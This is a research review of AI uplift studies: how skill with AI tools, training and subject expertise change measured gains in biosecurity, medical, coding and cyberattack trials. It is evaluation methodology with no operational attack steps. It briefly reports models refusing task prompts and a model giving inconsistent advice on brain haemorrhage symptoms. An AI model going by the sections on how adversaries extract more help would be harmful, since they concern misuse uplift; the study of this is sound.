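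People with several models can also compare their answers. If two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with five options, and their errors are independent and evenly spread, they will agree on 40% of questions and be right on 90% of those. When two models disagreed about a laboratory detail, one of Zhang and colleagues' novices did outside research to settle the matter. But models often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Another novice, working on a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, reported not feeling stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers, though the models averaged only about 11% on these questions when working alone.

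### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices long sessions with several models at once. They used two cohorts.

The first cohort was ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, switching between AI and no AI with each task. The researchers paid most of them by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The second cohort was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition, and each typically completed one coding or long design task.

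Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, a written design exercise with two hours of reading and six parts. Participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it every half hour. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint.

The AI users had access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages. Participants used Deep Research, which the organisers limited to one request an hour, on 37.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

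Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, with a headline odds ratio of 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, and from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 0.167 to 0.778, but the researchers assigned only 15 people to it. Those scores would match one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it. On another coding task, both groups scored zero, a floor effect that hides any difference between them.

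Despite these gains, the best model working alone usually scored higher than the novices who had access to it.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) |

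Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception. There is only thin evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions, though it may be true. The study used 18 of these questions, with one participant per question, so the participants' score of 0.278 would mean five right answers. The best model's score is equivalent to about four. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because a few participants found the questions posted in full online.

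AI didn't improve scores on Long-Form Virology. The average was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. People with AI did better on one part, worse on three and the same on another. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one, which may have left the AI with less to add. Over-reliance on the models could produce the same pattern, and the scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

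Scores with AI rose over time on most benchmarks, while scores without it hardly moved. Long-Form Virology was again the exception, where the AI group's scores fell slightly. Scale Labs reports in its account of the study that the advantage from AI often grew as participants spent longer on a task. This is good evidence that a novice who persists can get more from a model than a single quick question would show.

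Many participants tried to use the models carefully. About 83% of those with AI mentioned verifying the output, and 52% expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. An AI system extracted these figures from the participants' written notes, so they cover only what people chose to mention. The figures also don't show how well anyone checked, and a novice who doesn't understand the subject may well replace a right answer with a wrong one.

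All the results in the table come from the cohort of ten, which is too small to give a good estimate of how much the benefit varies between people. Suppose the true gain from AI has a standard deviation of 15 points across people. With ten people, the average gain has a standard error of at least 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many questions each person answers. The ten also had two months of practice, and anything they learned from the AI could have helped them on later questions they answered without it, making the measured uplift smaller.

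Some people in both cohorts had evaluated language models and written prompts before. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many, or report their scores separately. If these people got more out of the models, the published uplift is too high for ordinary novices and may be too low for a group of only skilled users. The two cohorts also did different tasks, so a larger gain in coding than in multiple-choice questions could be due as much to differences between the people as to differences between the tasks.

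### What the gap between model and person shows

If participants can submit the model's own answer, a proficient user should score at least roughly what the model scores alone. Someone who pasted each question from the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test into the best model and copied the result could have expected to score about 0.49, nearly twice what the novices with AI scored. The novices therefore either didn't get the help that was available or got it and didn't use it. This matters for a misuse study because a real adversary might waste less of that help.

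This reasoning requires the person and the model to take the same test, and often they don't. In Long-Form Virology, the models had to find the literature themselves, while the people were given the paper. The organisers also accidentally left out some of the people's instructions, so they graded the last part of the people's work on seven criteria instead of ten. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. The novices with AI beat the average model on this task, but given these differences, that doesn't show that they improved on what the models could do. Comparisons with experts have a similar problem. Novices with AI scored 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test against 0.222 for experts without AI, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90.

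People using a model can also score higher than the model does alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people solving reasoning problems with and without AI in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that these people also improved significantly on problems the AI could not solve alone. A wrong answer from the AI can still contain a useful step. Some of the improvement may come from attempting the problem a second time, since the analysis compares the answers people gave with AI to the answers they gave alone. Even so, a proficient person with a model can probably do things that neither could do separately.

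*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled many experiments and found that results varied greatly. Whether a person and an AI working together outperformed the better of the two alone depended on the type of task and, much more strongly, on how well each did alone.

A high score on questions is also weak evidence of success in physical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now beat PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions, and that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol of a group using only the internet. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, however, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. The people, tasks and models were different, so the contrast doesn't isolate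 the effect of handling real materials. But it is a good reason not to treat the difference between 0.253 and 0.492 as extra danger in a laboratory.

### Where the help went in a medical trial

Bean and colleagues' trial shows where participants lost the benefit of the model's help. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

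When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. Compared with the control group, they showed about zero uplift in choosing the right action and significantly negative uplift in naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

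The transcripts show two large losses in the naming of conditions.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant (average of the three) | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of about 26 points, comes mostly from how participants asked questions and supplied context. The second, of at least 34 points, occurred after the right condition had appeared on the participant's screen. On average, models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore chose among the model's suggestions only slightly better than chance.

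The models' behaviour was partly responsible. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The highest figure may also overstate the models' accuracy, because one match was enough to count as correct and a longer list is more likely to contain one.

These participants were ordinary members of the public, paid £2.25 each, using models from 2024. The trial is therefore evidence about how people used AI then, but weak evidence about a determined person who has practised for months. Medical students did much better in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. Nearly all the students had used language models before, but they also knew enough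 medicine to recognise which symptoms mattered. Either could explain why they did better.

Tests without real participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with an AI system acting as a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. *ChatBench* (2025) found a similar result outside medicine. It turned 396 exam questions into conversations between people and two models, and a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it.

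### Measuring the skill

Studying how uplift varies with proficiency requires measuring proficiency, and the easy measures are poor. Self-ratings are quick to collect, but people who are right only 45% of the time when they feel certain may judge their own skill about as poorly.

Questions about past use have factual answers, but 65 of the 68 medical students had used language models before, so a yes-or-no question could separate only three of them from the rest. Asking about frequency would distinguish better between participants, but someone who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up emails may never have had to spot a technical mistake in its answers.

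A pre-test measures the skill more directly. Before random assignment, researchers could give every participant a short task, unrelated to the study, to do with an AI system. It might require them to find a planted error or notice that the model lacks a necessary fact. Participants could also do a similar task without AI, so that researchers don't mistake general ability for skill with the tool. Both arms must take the test, because it may teach people something and because the analysis needs comparable scores. A short test will be noisy, and if half the variation in its scores is chance, a simple analysis will find only about half the true increase in uplift for each point of skill.

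Riedl and Weidmann offer a statistical way of separating the two abilities. In simplified form, person i has an ability θ when working alone and an ability κ when working with AI, and question j has a difficulty d:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θᵢ − dⱼ

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κᵢ − dⱼ

Suppose two people both have θ = 0, and the question has d = 0, so each has a 50% chance of answering correctly without AI. If one has κ = 0.5 and the other has κ = 2, their chances with AI are 62% and 88%. They look identical in the control condition, but one gains 12 percentage points from AI and the other gains 38.

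Riedl and Rosas report that a model with two separate abilities fits the data clearly better than a model with only one, improving the predictive score by 50.9 (standard error 10.2). Riedl and Weidmann report average gains of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with a much weaker model. In the medical trial, people gained nothing from GPT-4o. One likely reason for the difference is that a reasoning problem comes with all its facts written down, so the user has less to leave out.

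Riedl and Weidmann also find that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicts how well people do with AI but not how well they do alone. This makes sense, because giving a model context requires working out what it hasn't been told. Riedl and Rosas go further, saying that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero get no benefit from AI. Their estimate for such people is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

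The method requires each person to answer many questions both with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues' first cohort did this, but its ten people are too few to show how the ability is distributed. In a trial like Hong and colleagues', each participant is in only one arm, so researchers never observe the same person's ability both with and without AI during the main task. They could still use the method on a pre-test that includes both conditions.

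The number of prompts people send during the study can be a misleading measure of skill, even though the software records it automatically. As with the usage data from the laboratory trial, the heaviest users may be the people who are struggling. Suppose skilled users send 10 prompts and succeed 60% of the time, while unskilled users send 30 and succeed 30% of the time, but would have succeeded only 20% of the time if they had stopped at 10. The extra prompts raised the unskilled users' success rate by 10 percentage points, but they are still 30 points behind the skilled users, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that using the AI does harm. The control arm also sends no prompts, so researchers can't use prompt counts to find a matching group without AI to compare with the heavy users.

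The content of the conversations is more informative than their number. Researchers can record whether a participant gave the model the necessary facts, as Bean and colleagues did for their 30 transcripts. They can also count how often each person adopted the model's right and wrong suggestions. A participant who accepts 90% of the right suggestions but only 30% of the wrong ones is showing judgement, unlike a trusting participant who accepts 90% of both, though they may have sent the same number of prompts.

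## What training before the study does

Participants may lose much of a model's help by using it badly, so researchers can try to train them before the measured task begins. This training and practice with the AI tools is called onboarding. It can improve participants' AI proficiency, but it can also teach them the subject, persuade them to use a tool they would have ignored, or make them trust it too much. Some of these changes raise the measured uplift and others lower it.

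### Forms of onboarding

The simplest choice is to give participants access to the AI but no training. This suits studies of how people use AI now, because many chatbot users have never taken a course in it. It provides only weak evidence about what a capable adversary could do, since a poor result may come from beginners' mistakes that a few days of practice would fix.

A leaflet or short video costs almost nothing and can explain that the model can search the web, or that it sometimes makes things up. This training also suits studies of how people use AI now, because ordinary users come across similar tips.

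A general course teaches people to write prompts, supply context and check answers, using exercises unrelated to the study's task. Hong and colleagues gave participants in their laboratory trial a four-hour introduction of this kind. People with a few hours of training are better prepared than most present users but much less practised than a determined adversary could be, so the result falls somewhere between the uplift for present users and the uplift for such an adversary.

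In task-specific coaching, an instructor shows participants how to use AI on the kind of work they are about to do. This probably raises scores faster than other forms of training, but it is also the most likely to teach participants the subject as well as how to use AI. Studies that use it can help estimate how much AI would help a capable adversary, but only one who could find a similar instructor.

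The last option is a long practice period, in which people spend weeks using the tools on harmless projects with little instruction. This is the best option for answering the question about the capable adversary, because an adversary could practice the same way alone. It is also expensive, and the people who stay to the end may be unusually motivated.

Researchers can also put the advice into the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which American doctors used a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. The doctors did not need to know to ask for criticism, which saves hours of teaching, but the result applies only to people who have that version of the tool or know how to write such instructions.

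### Four groups and three answers

Researchers must also decide whether to train one arm or both, whatever form the training takes. Suppose a course in using AI also teaches some useful biology, and the success rates are as follows.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 14% |
| AI | 16% | 26% |

If only the treatment arm takes the course, the researchers will compare 26% success with AI and the course to 10% with neither, and report a gain of 16 points. But 4 of those points come from the course alone, since it raises success from 10% to 14% among people without AI. AI adds 12 points if both arms take the course (from 14% to 26%) and 6 points if neither does (from 10% to 16%).

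All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. AI access adds 6 points for people without training, which is close to the question about present use. It adds 12 points for people who have taken the course, which is closer to the question about a capable adversary. The AI and the course together add 16 points, which would interest an employer considering buying both. That combined figure is too high for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker could learn the biology without the model.

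The 16 points consist of 6 from the AI alone, 4 from the course alone and another 6 that appear only when people have both:

26 − 16 − 14 + 10 = 6.

Those last 6 points are the gain from using the AI more skilfully, and researchers need all four groups to measure them directly. With these success rates, a study with two trained arms needs about 170 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the extra 6 points with the same reliability takes about 1,170 people in each of four groups, or nearly 4,700 in total, whereas Hong and colleagues had 153. In most uplift studies, researchers can therefore only pick one level of training and give it to everybody.

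When both arms take the same AI course, though, the control participants spend hours learning to use a tool they can't have, while a real person without AI would have spent those hours on something more useful. The trial in *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* avoided this problem by giving one group five minutes of training in ChatGPT and the other five minutes in searching the medical literature.

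In the invented example, an equally long course in finding and reading research papers might raise the control arm to 18% instead of 14%. The difference between the arms would then be 8 points instead of 12. This figure combines the effects of AI access and the two courses, but it may be the most relevant one for an attacker with a month to prepare, who can spend it learning to use AI or learning the subject.

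### The consulting study of 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, suggests that training can make people do worse. It compared management consultants who had no AI, GPT-4 alone, or GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it. The researchers chose one task to be too hard for GPT-4. In it, participants used interview comments and financial data to write a memo that recommended a course of action and explained why.

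According to MIT Sloan, performance on this task was 13 percentage points lower than in the control group with GPT-4 alone, and 24 points lower with GPT-4 and the overview. Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people tended to "switch off their brains" and follow the AI, which was more likely to be wrong.

The overview did not help here, though chance may account for some of the 11-point difference between the two AI groups. It may have done harm by leading people to adopt more of the model's answers, which lowers scores when the model is worse at the task than its user.

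The numbers are out of date, because GPT-4 is more than three years old and a task chosen to be too hard for it may be easy for a current model. But a course that teaches people to use AI more, without teaching them when to ignore it, can still lower uplift on any task the model does badly.

### Ten minutes for law students

Training can also help mainly by getting people to use the tool. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam on identifying the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, the second could choose to use a language model, and the third had the same choice but first received about ten minutes of training.

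Among students with access to the model, 26% of the untrained ones used it, compared with 41% of the trained ones. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, or about a third of a letter grade (P = 0.027). Students with access but no training did not score higher than students with no access, and they wrote shorter answers.

Chen and Bao estimate that training worked mostly by increasing use of the model rather than by making existing users better at it, though they caution that the intervals are wide. As a rough check, if the whole gain came from the extra 15% of students who used the model, those students must have gained an average of 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or almost two full letter grades. This is hard to believe of a tool that had no measurable effect on the group with untrained access. More likely, the training also helped students who would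 have used the model anyway, or it taught something about the exam, or the true gain is smaller than 0.27.

No group in the study received training without AI (the 14% cell in the invented example), so we can't rule out that the ten minutes of training taught some exam technique. The study does show that "access" can mean very little when use is optional. If three-quarters of the treatment arm in a misuse study ignored the model, readers could learn almost nothing from the average about an attacker who chose to use it.

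### Twenty hours for doctors

Some doctors have had much longer training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of licensed doctors in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The trial's public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the work, says every participant completed 20 hours, including practice in recognising when the AI was wrong.

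After the training, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with or without the model, and 58 finished. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those using conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case, so the gain did not come from working longer.

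This is a large effect of AI access among trained people, and it corresponds to the 12 points in the example. The trial can't show how much the 20 hours of training contributed, because all participants received it.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, whose doctors had no such course, is only a rough substitute for the missing comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the trial's fifty doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was 16 points better than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it got about an eighth of the improvement that copying its answers would have given them. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so the trained doctors gained 27.5 of a possible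 39 points, or about 70%.

Training could well be part of the reason, but so could differences between the trials in models and doctors. The Pakistani control group also scored more than 30 points lower than Goh's, and doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis have more reason to accept a model's suggestion. Goh and colleagues suggested that ineffective prompting and doctors sticking to their first impressions contributed to their result, but according to the review, they tested neither explanation. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to take the Pakistani course or not would be much better evidence than this comparison.

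A high score after training also doesn't show that people have learned to reject bad answers, because in both trials the model was usually right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more direct test, in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training received model advice with or without errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the first Pakistani trial, later ran a trial of small changes meant to discourage doctors from following the model too readily, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This suggests that they did not expect training alone to be enough.

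Other studies of training are harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher using AI after a tailored course than before it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to the course, and those who finished both tests were probably keener on AI than most. Their scores may also have risen partly because they were taking a second test.

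*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. How much the model helped depended on how well people could question it and then filter and verify its answers, not on their university grades or prior knowledge. Anand sensibly recommends that firms give employees short training in these skills, but they may take far longer to learn than a short course allows. Giving participants conceptual maps of the material narrowed the spread of results, so some people may need structure more than a course in AI.

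Better evidence may come from *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), which compares workers at a global bank with and without targeted training. The researchers are assigning training to whole groups of workers instead of individuals, which should make untrained workers less likely to pick up the lessons from trained ones. The trial is due to run until June 2027.

### METR's software developers

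The most closely examined case of possible undertraining is a software trial run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

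The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features. METR gave them basic live training and checked that they could use Cursor to edit files in their own project, accept changes and go back to an earlier version. METR also gave them feedback during the study. Nearly all had used language models before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only seven of the 16 had used Cursor, so the slowdown might have come from developers struggling with a new tool.

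Becker and colleagues found several reasons to doubt this. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. The slowdown was similar when the researchers excluded up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with the tool. Developers who used nearly identical editors with and without AI had no new keyboard shortcuts or menus to learn, but they were still 24% slower with AI. The researchers also thought the developers used Cursor about as well as they themselves did, but this is evidence of skill only if the researchers were good at using it.

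The main evidence that Cursor might help only after long practice was a single developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it, who was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI. Counting both as experienced changes the group's estimated speed-up from 25% to about zero.

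An effect of zero is still better than a 19% slowdown, so long practice may help, but two people are too few to establish that. The comparison between developers with and without Cursor experience is also weaker than it looks because, judging by the width of the overall confidence interval, the two groups would have had to differ by nearly 40 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

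Becker and colleagues note that people who have used AI for a long time may have become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if they had become no better at using it. The same could happen in a misuse study that gave everyone months of AI practice and then took the AI away from half of them.

Unfamiliarity with the basics of Cursor probably did not cause the slowdown. METR found better support for other causes, such as the size of the projects, the developers' deep knowledge of them and the unreliability of the AI. The developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. It is not known whether hundreds of hours of practice would have turned the slowdown into a speedup, and METR lists the developers' skill with AI among the factors whose effect is unclear.

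The follow-up study's results were more favorable to the tools than the first trial's, but they were inconclusive. METR (2026) began the study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks done with AI took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

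For the returning developers, this is a change of 37 points from the original average, which is roughly what you would expect if they had needed several months to learn. But the tools had also improved, and by then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a coding task with little supervision. The ten who came back may also have differed from the six who didn't, and both of the new intervals include zero.

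METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

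Long onboarding could create the same problem in a misuse study. The better people become with AI, the less they will want to be in the control arm, and those who leave the study may be the ones who would have gained most from AI.

Researchers can't rely on participants to tell them whether onboarding has worked. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group surveyed, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

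### How much practice to give

The case for long onboarding is that a serious adversary can practise. They could learn to supply context and spot mistakes on harmless projects, using ordinary commercial models, and nobody would have reason to notice. If participants get four hours of training and an adversary takes four months, the study will probably underestimate how much AI could help that adversary.

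One argument against extensive training is that many would-be attackers wouldn't bother to practise. If most would give up after an afternoon, a study of people with months of practice will describe a small minority. How much this minority adds to the danger depends on the task. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 would-be attackers practise for months and the other 950 don't. If AI raises the success rate by 12 percentage points for the first group and 6 for the second, as in the earlier example, it leads to 6 extra successes in the first and 57 in the second, so a study with little training would capture most of the added danger.

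On a much harder task, AI might add 5 points for practised users and only 0.1 for the others. The practised group would account for 2.5 extra successes and everyone else for about 1. A study with untrained participants would find almost no uplift and miss most of the danger. Long onboarding therefore matters most for hard tasks, where beginners almost always fail with or without AI and where developers most need a reliable answer.

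The other argument is that the training may be better than anything an attacker could get. The people who design a course for an uplift study often know which model is best at each step, where the models tend to go wrong and what the graders will look for. An instructor who has seen the task may steer participants towards the right approach without meaning to. If coached participants do well, some of their success is due to the coach. This objection is strong against expert coaching but weak against practice, because an attacker can practise without an expert.

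When a study is about a capable adversary, it is usually better to give participants a long period of practice on harmless projects, using only publicly available guides and no coaching from anyone who knows the measured task. The control arm should have the same number of hours to prepare, preferably spent searching and reading. Expert coaching makes sense only if the target population would also have an expert, such as a group that includes a skilled AI user.

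Long practice won't always be worthwhile, and the developers in METR's study showed no clear improvement over 50 hours. Researchers can check whether more practice would help by giving participants a short scored exercise every few days during onboarding. If scores are still rising when the main task begins, an adversary who practised for longer would probably get more from the AI than the participants do. If scores levelled off after the first week, another month of the same practice would probably have changed little.

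## How participants' subject expertise changes the result

Subject expertise, unlike skill with AI tools, helps people in both arms, so more of it can raise uplift or lower it.

### Two opposed mechanisms

AI may help novices most because it gives them knowledge they lack. Someone who has never attacked a computer network doesn't know which tools exist or what to try first, and a chatbot can tell them in seconds, while a professional learns almost nothing from the same answer. Researchers call this pattern skill-levelling because weaker participants catch up with stronger ones.

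AI may help experts most because they know which details to put in a question and are more likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. For example, a task might have ten steps, where one mistake ruins the result. Working alone, a novice gets each step right half the time and almost never finishes, while an expert gets each step right about 93% of the time and finishes half the time. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time. The novice copies its answers, while the expert corrects half of its mistakes, getting 95% of steps right. The second row of the table shows results for the same people on a task with thirty steps.

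| Steps | Novice alone | Novice with AI | Expert alone | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | about 0% | 4% | 12% | 21% |

On the short task, the novice gains 35 percentage points and the expert gains 10. On the long task, the novice gains 4 and the expert gains 9. The AI's knowledge helps a novice a lot on a short task, but on a long task the AI's occasional mistakes add up, and being able to catch them matters more.

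### How task difficulty decides who gains more

Difficulty can produce this reversal without either mechanism. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success, and an expert's odds are always 20 times a novice's.

| Task | Novices | Novices' gain | Experts | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% to 75% | 25 points | 95% to 98% | 3 points |
| Medium | 10% to 25% | 15 points | 69% to 87% | 18 points |
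| Hard | 1% to 3% | 2 points | 17% to 38% | 21 points |

Experts have almost no room to improve on the easy task, and novices stay close to zero on the hard one. Researchers who used only the easy task would therefore report skill-levelling, while those who used only the hard task would report that AI helps experts most. Both findings would be correct for the task used, but neither would show that AI suits novices and experts equally well in this example.

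A difference in percentage points is therefore weak evidence for either mechanism. Researchers can learn more by using tasks of varying difficulty and also comparing odds ratios. If the odds ratio is consistently larger for one group, AI probably suits that group better.

A hacking competition on the Hack The Box platform had similarly mixed results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Their advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges and shrank on the hardest ones, and they left three challenges unsolved.

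The figures for speed point the other way. Among the top teams, those with AI were several times faster than those without it, while across all teams that solved challenges, those with AI were slightly slower. AI may have helped weaker teams mainly to solve more and stronger teams mainly to work faster. (The slower average could also arise because AI got weaker teams through challenges they would otherwise have failed, and they took a long time over them.)

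The teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned. The organisers also ranked teams by their results in the same competition, so a mediocre team that reached the top 5% because of AI would count as elite. Researchers need a measure of expertise from before participants get the AI.

### RAND's cyberattack trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 157 participants in different skill tiers, including novices and technical participants. Some of the more technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, according to a follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues.

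Half the participants had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Three were attack chains, each a series of questions that made up a complete attack. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

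On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates of uplift in chain completion were generally not statistically significant across the skill tiers.

The harder chains show a floor effect, so we can't use them to tell how expertise affects the result. The floor effect also depends on the AI available at the time, since Sperisen and colleagues later found that AI agents could solve every challenge in under an hour.

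Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, which looks like skill-levelling. Aguirre and colleagues suggest this interpretation but call the evidence limited. As a rough calculation, if half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and 18 points corresponds to seven people. If about half the novices in each arm succeeded, their gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would have a margin of error of about 31 points if the tiers were equal in size. On these assumptions, the data could not rule out that technical participants gained considerably more than novices.

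Even if the gap is real, it could exist because the technical participants had less room to improve. Suppose that with AI, novices went from 40% to 58% and technical participants from 90% to 95%. AI would then have roughly doubled the odds of success in both groups, and the gains would differ (18 percentage points versus 5) only because the chain was easier for people with technical experience.

### What the RAND trial found about speed, early steps and refusals

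Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant. Comparisons among people who finish are also hard to interpret when there is a time limit. Suppose people succeed at a constant rate and would take 20 hours on average without AI and 10 hours with it. Among those who finish within eight hours, the average time would be about 3.7 hours without AI and 3.5 with it, because the limit excludes the slow attempts. The finishers' average times would differ by only about 7%, even though AI doubled people's speed.

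RAND's ratio of 2.2 could therefore reflect an even larger effect on novices' speed, or it could be chance, since a few unusually quick people can change the average when few finish. It is not a reliable estimate of the speed-up a typical novice would get.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making every step easier by the same amount. The term doesn't refer to training before the study.

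This can produce a large gain at the start of a chain but a small one at the end. Suppose a chain has four questions, and AI raises the share of novices who answer the first from 40% to 70%. If half of those who reach each later question answer it, with or without AI, the share who finish would rise from 5% to just under 9%. The 30-point gain on the first question would shrink to less than 4 points for the complete attack, and a trial of this size would almost certainly miss a difference that small.

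It also matters whether AI helped early on by adding to participants' skill or to their motivation. A determined attacker would have kept going anyway, so uplift from encouragement would not apply to them. But encouragement could increase the number of attackers, because someone who would have given up after an hour now has a reason to carry on. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers. A trial could separate the two explanations by paying participants for every hour they continue, because AI would then add less to their motivation.

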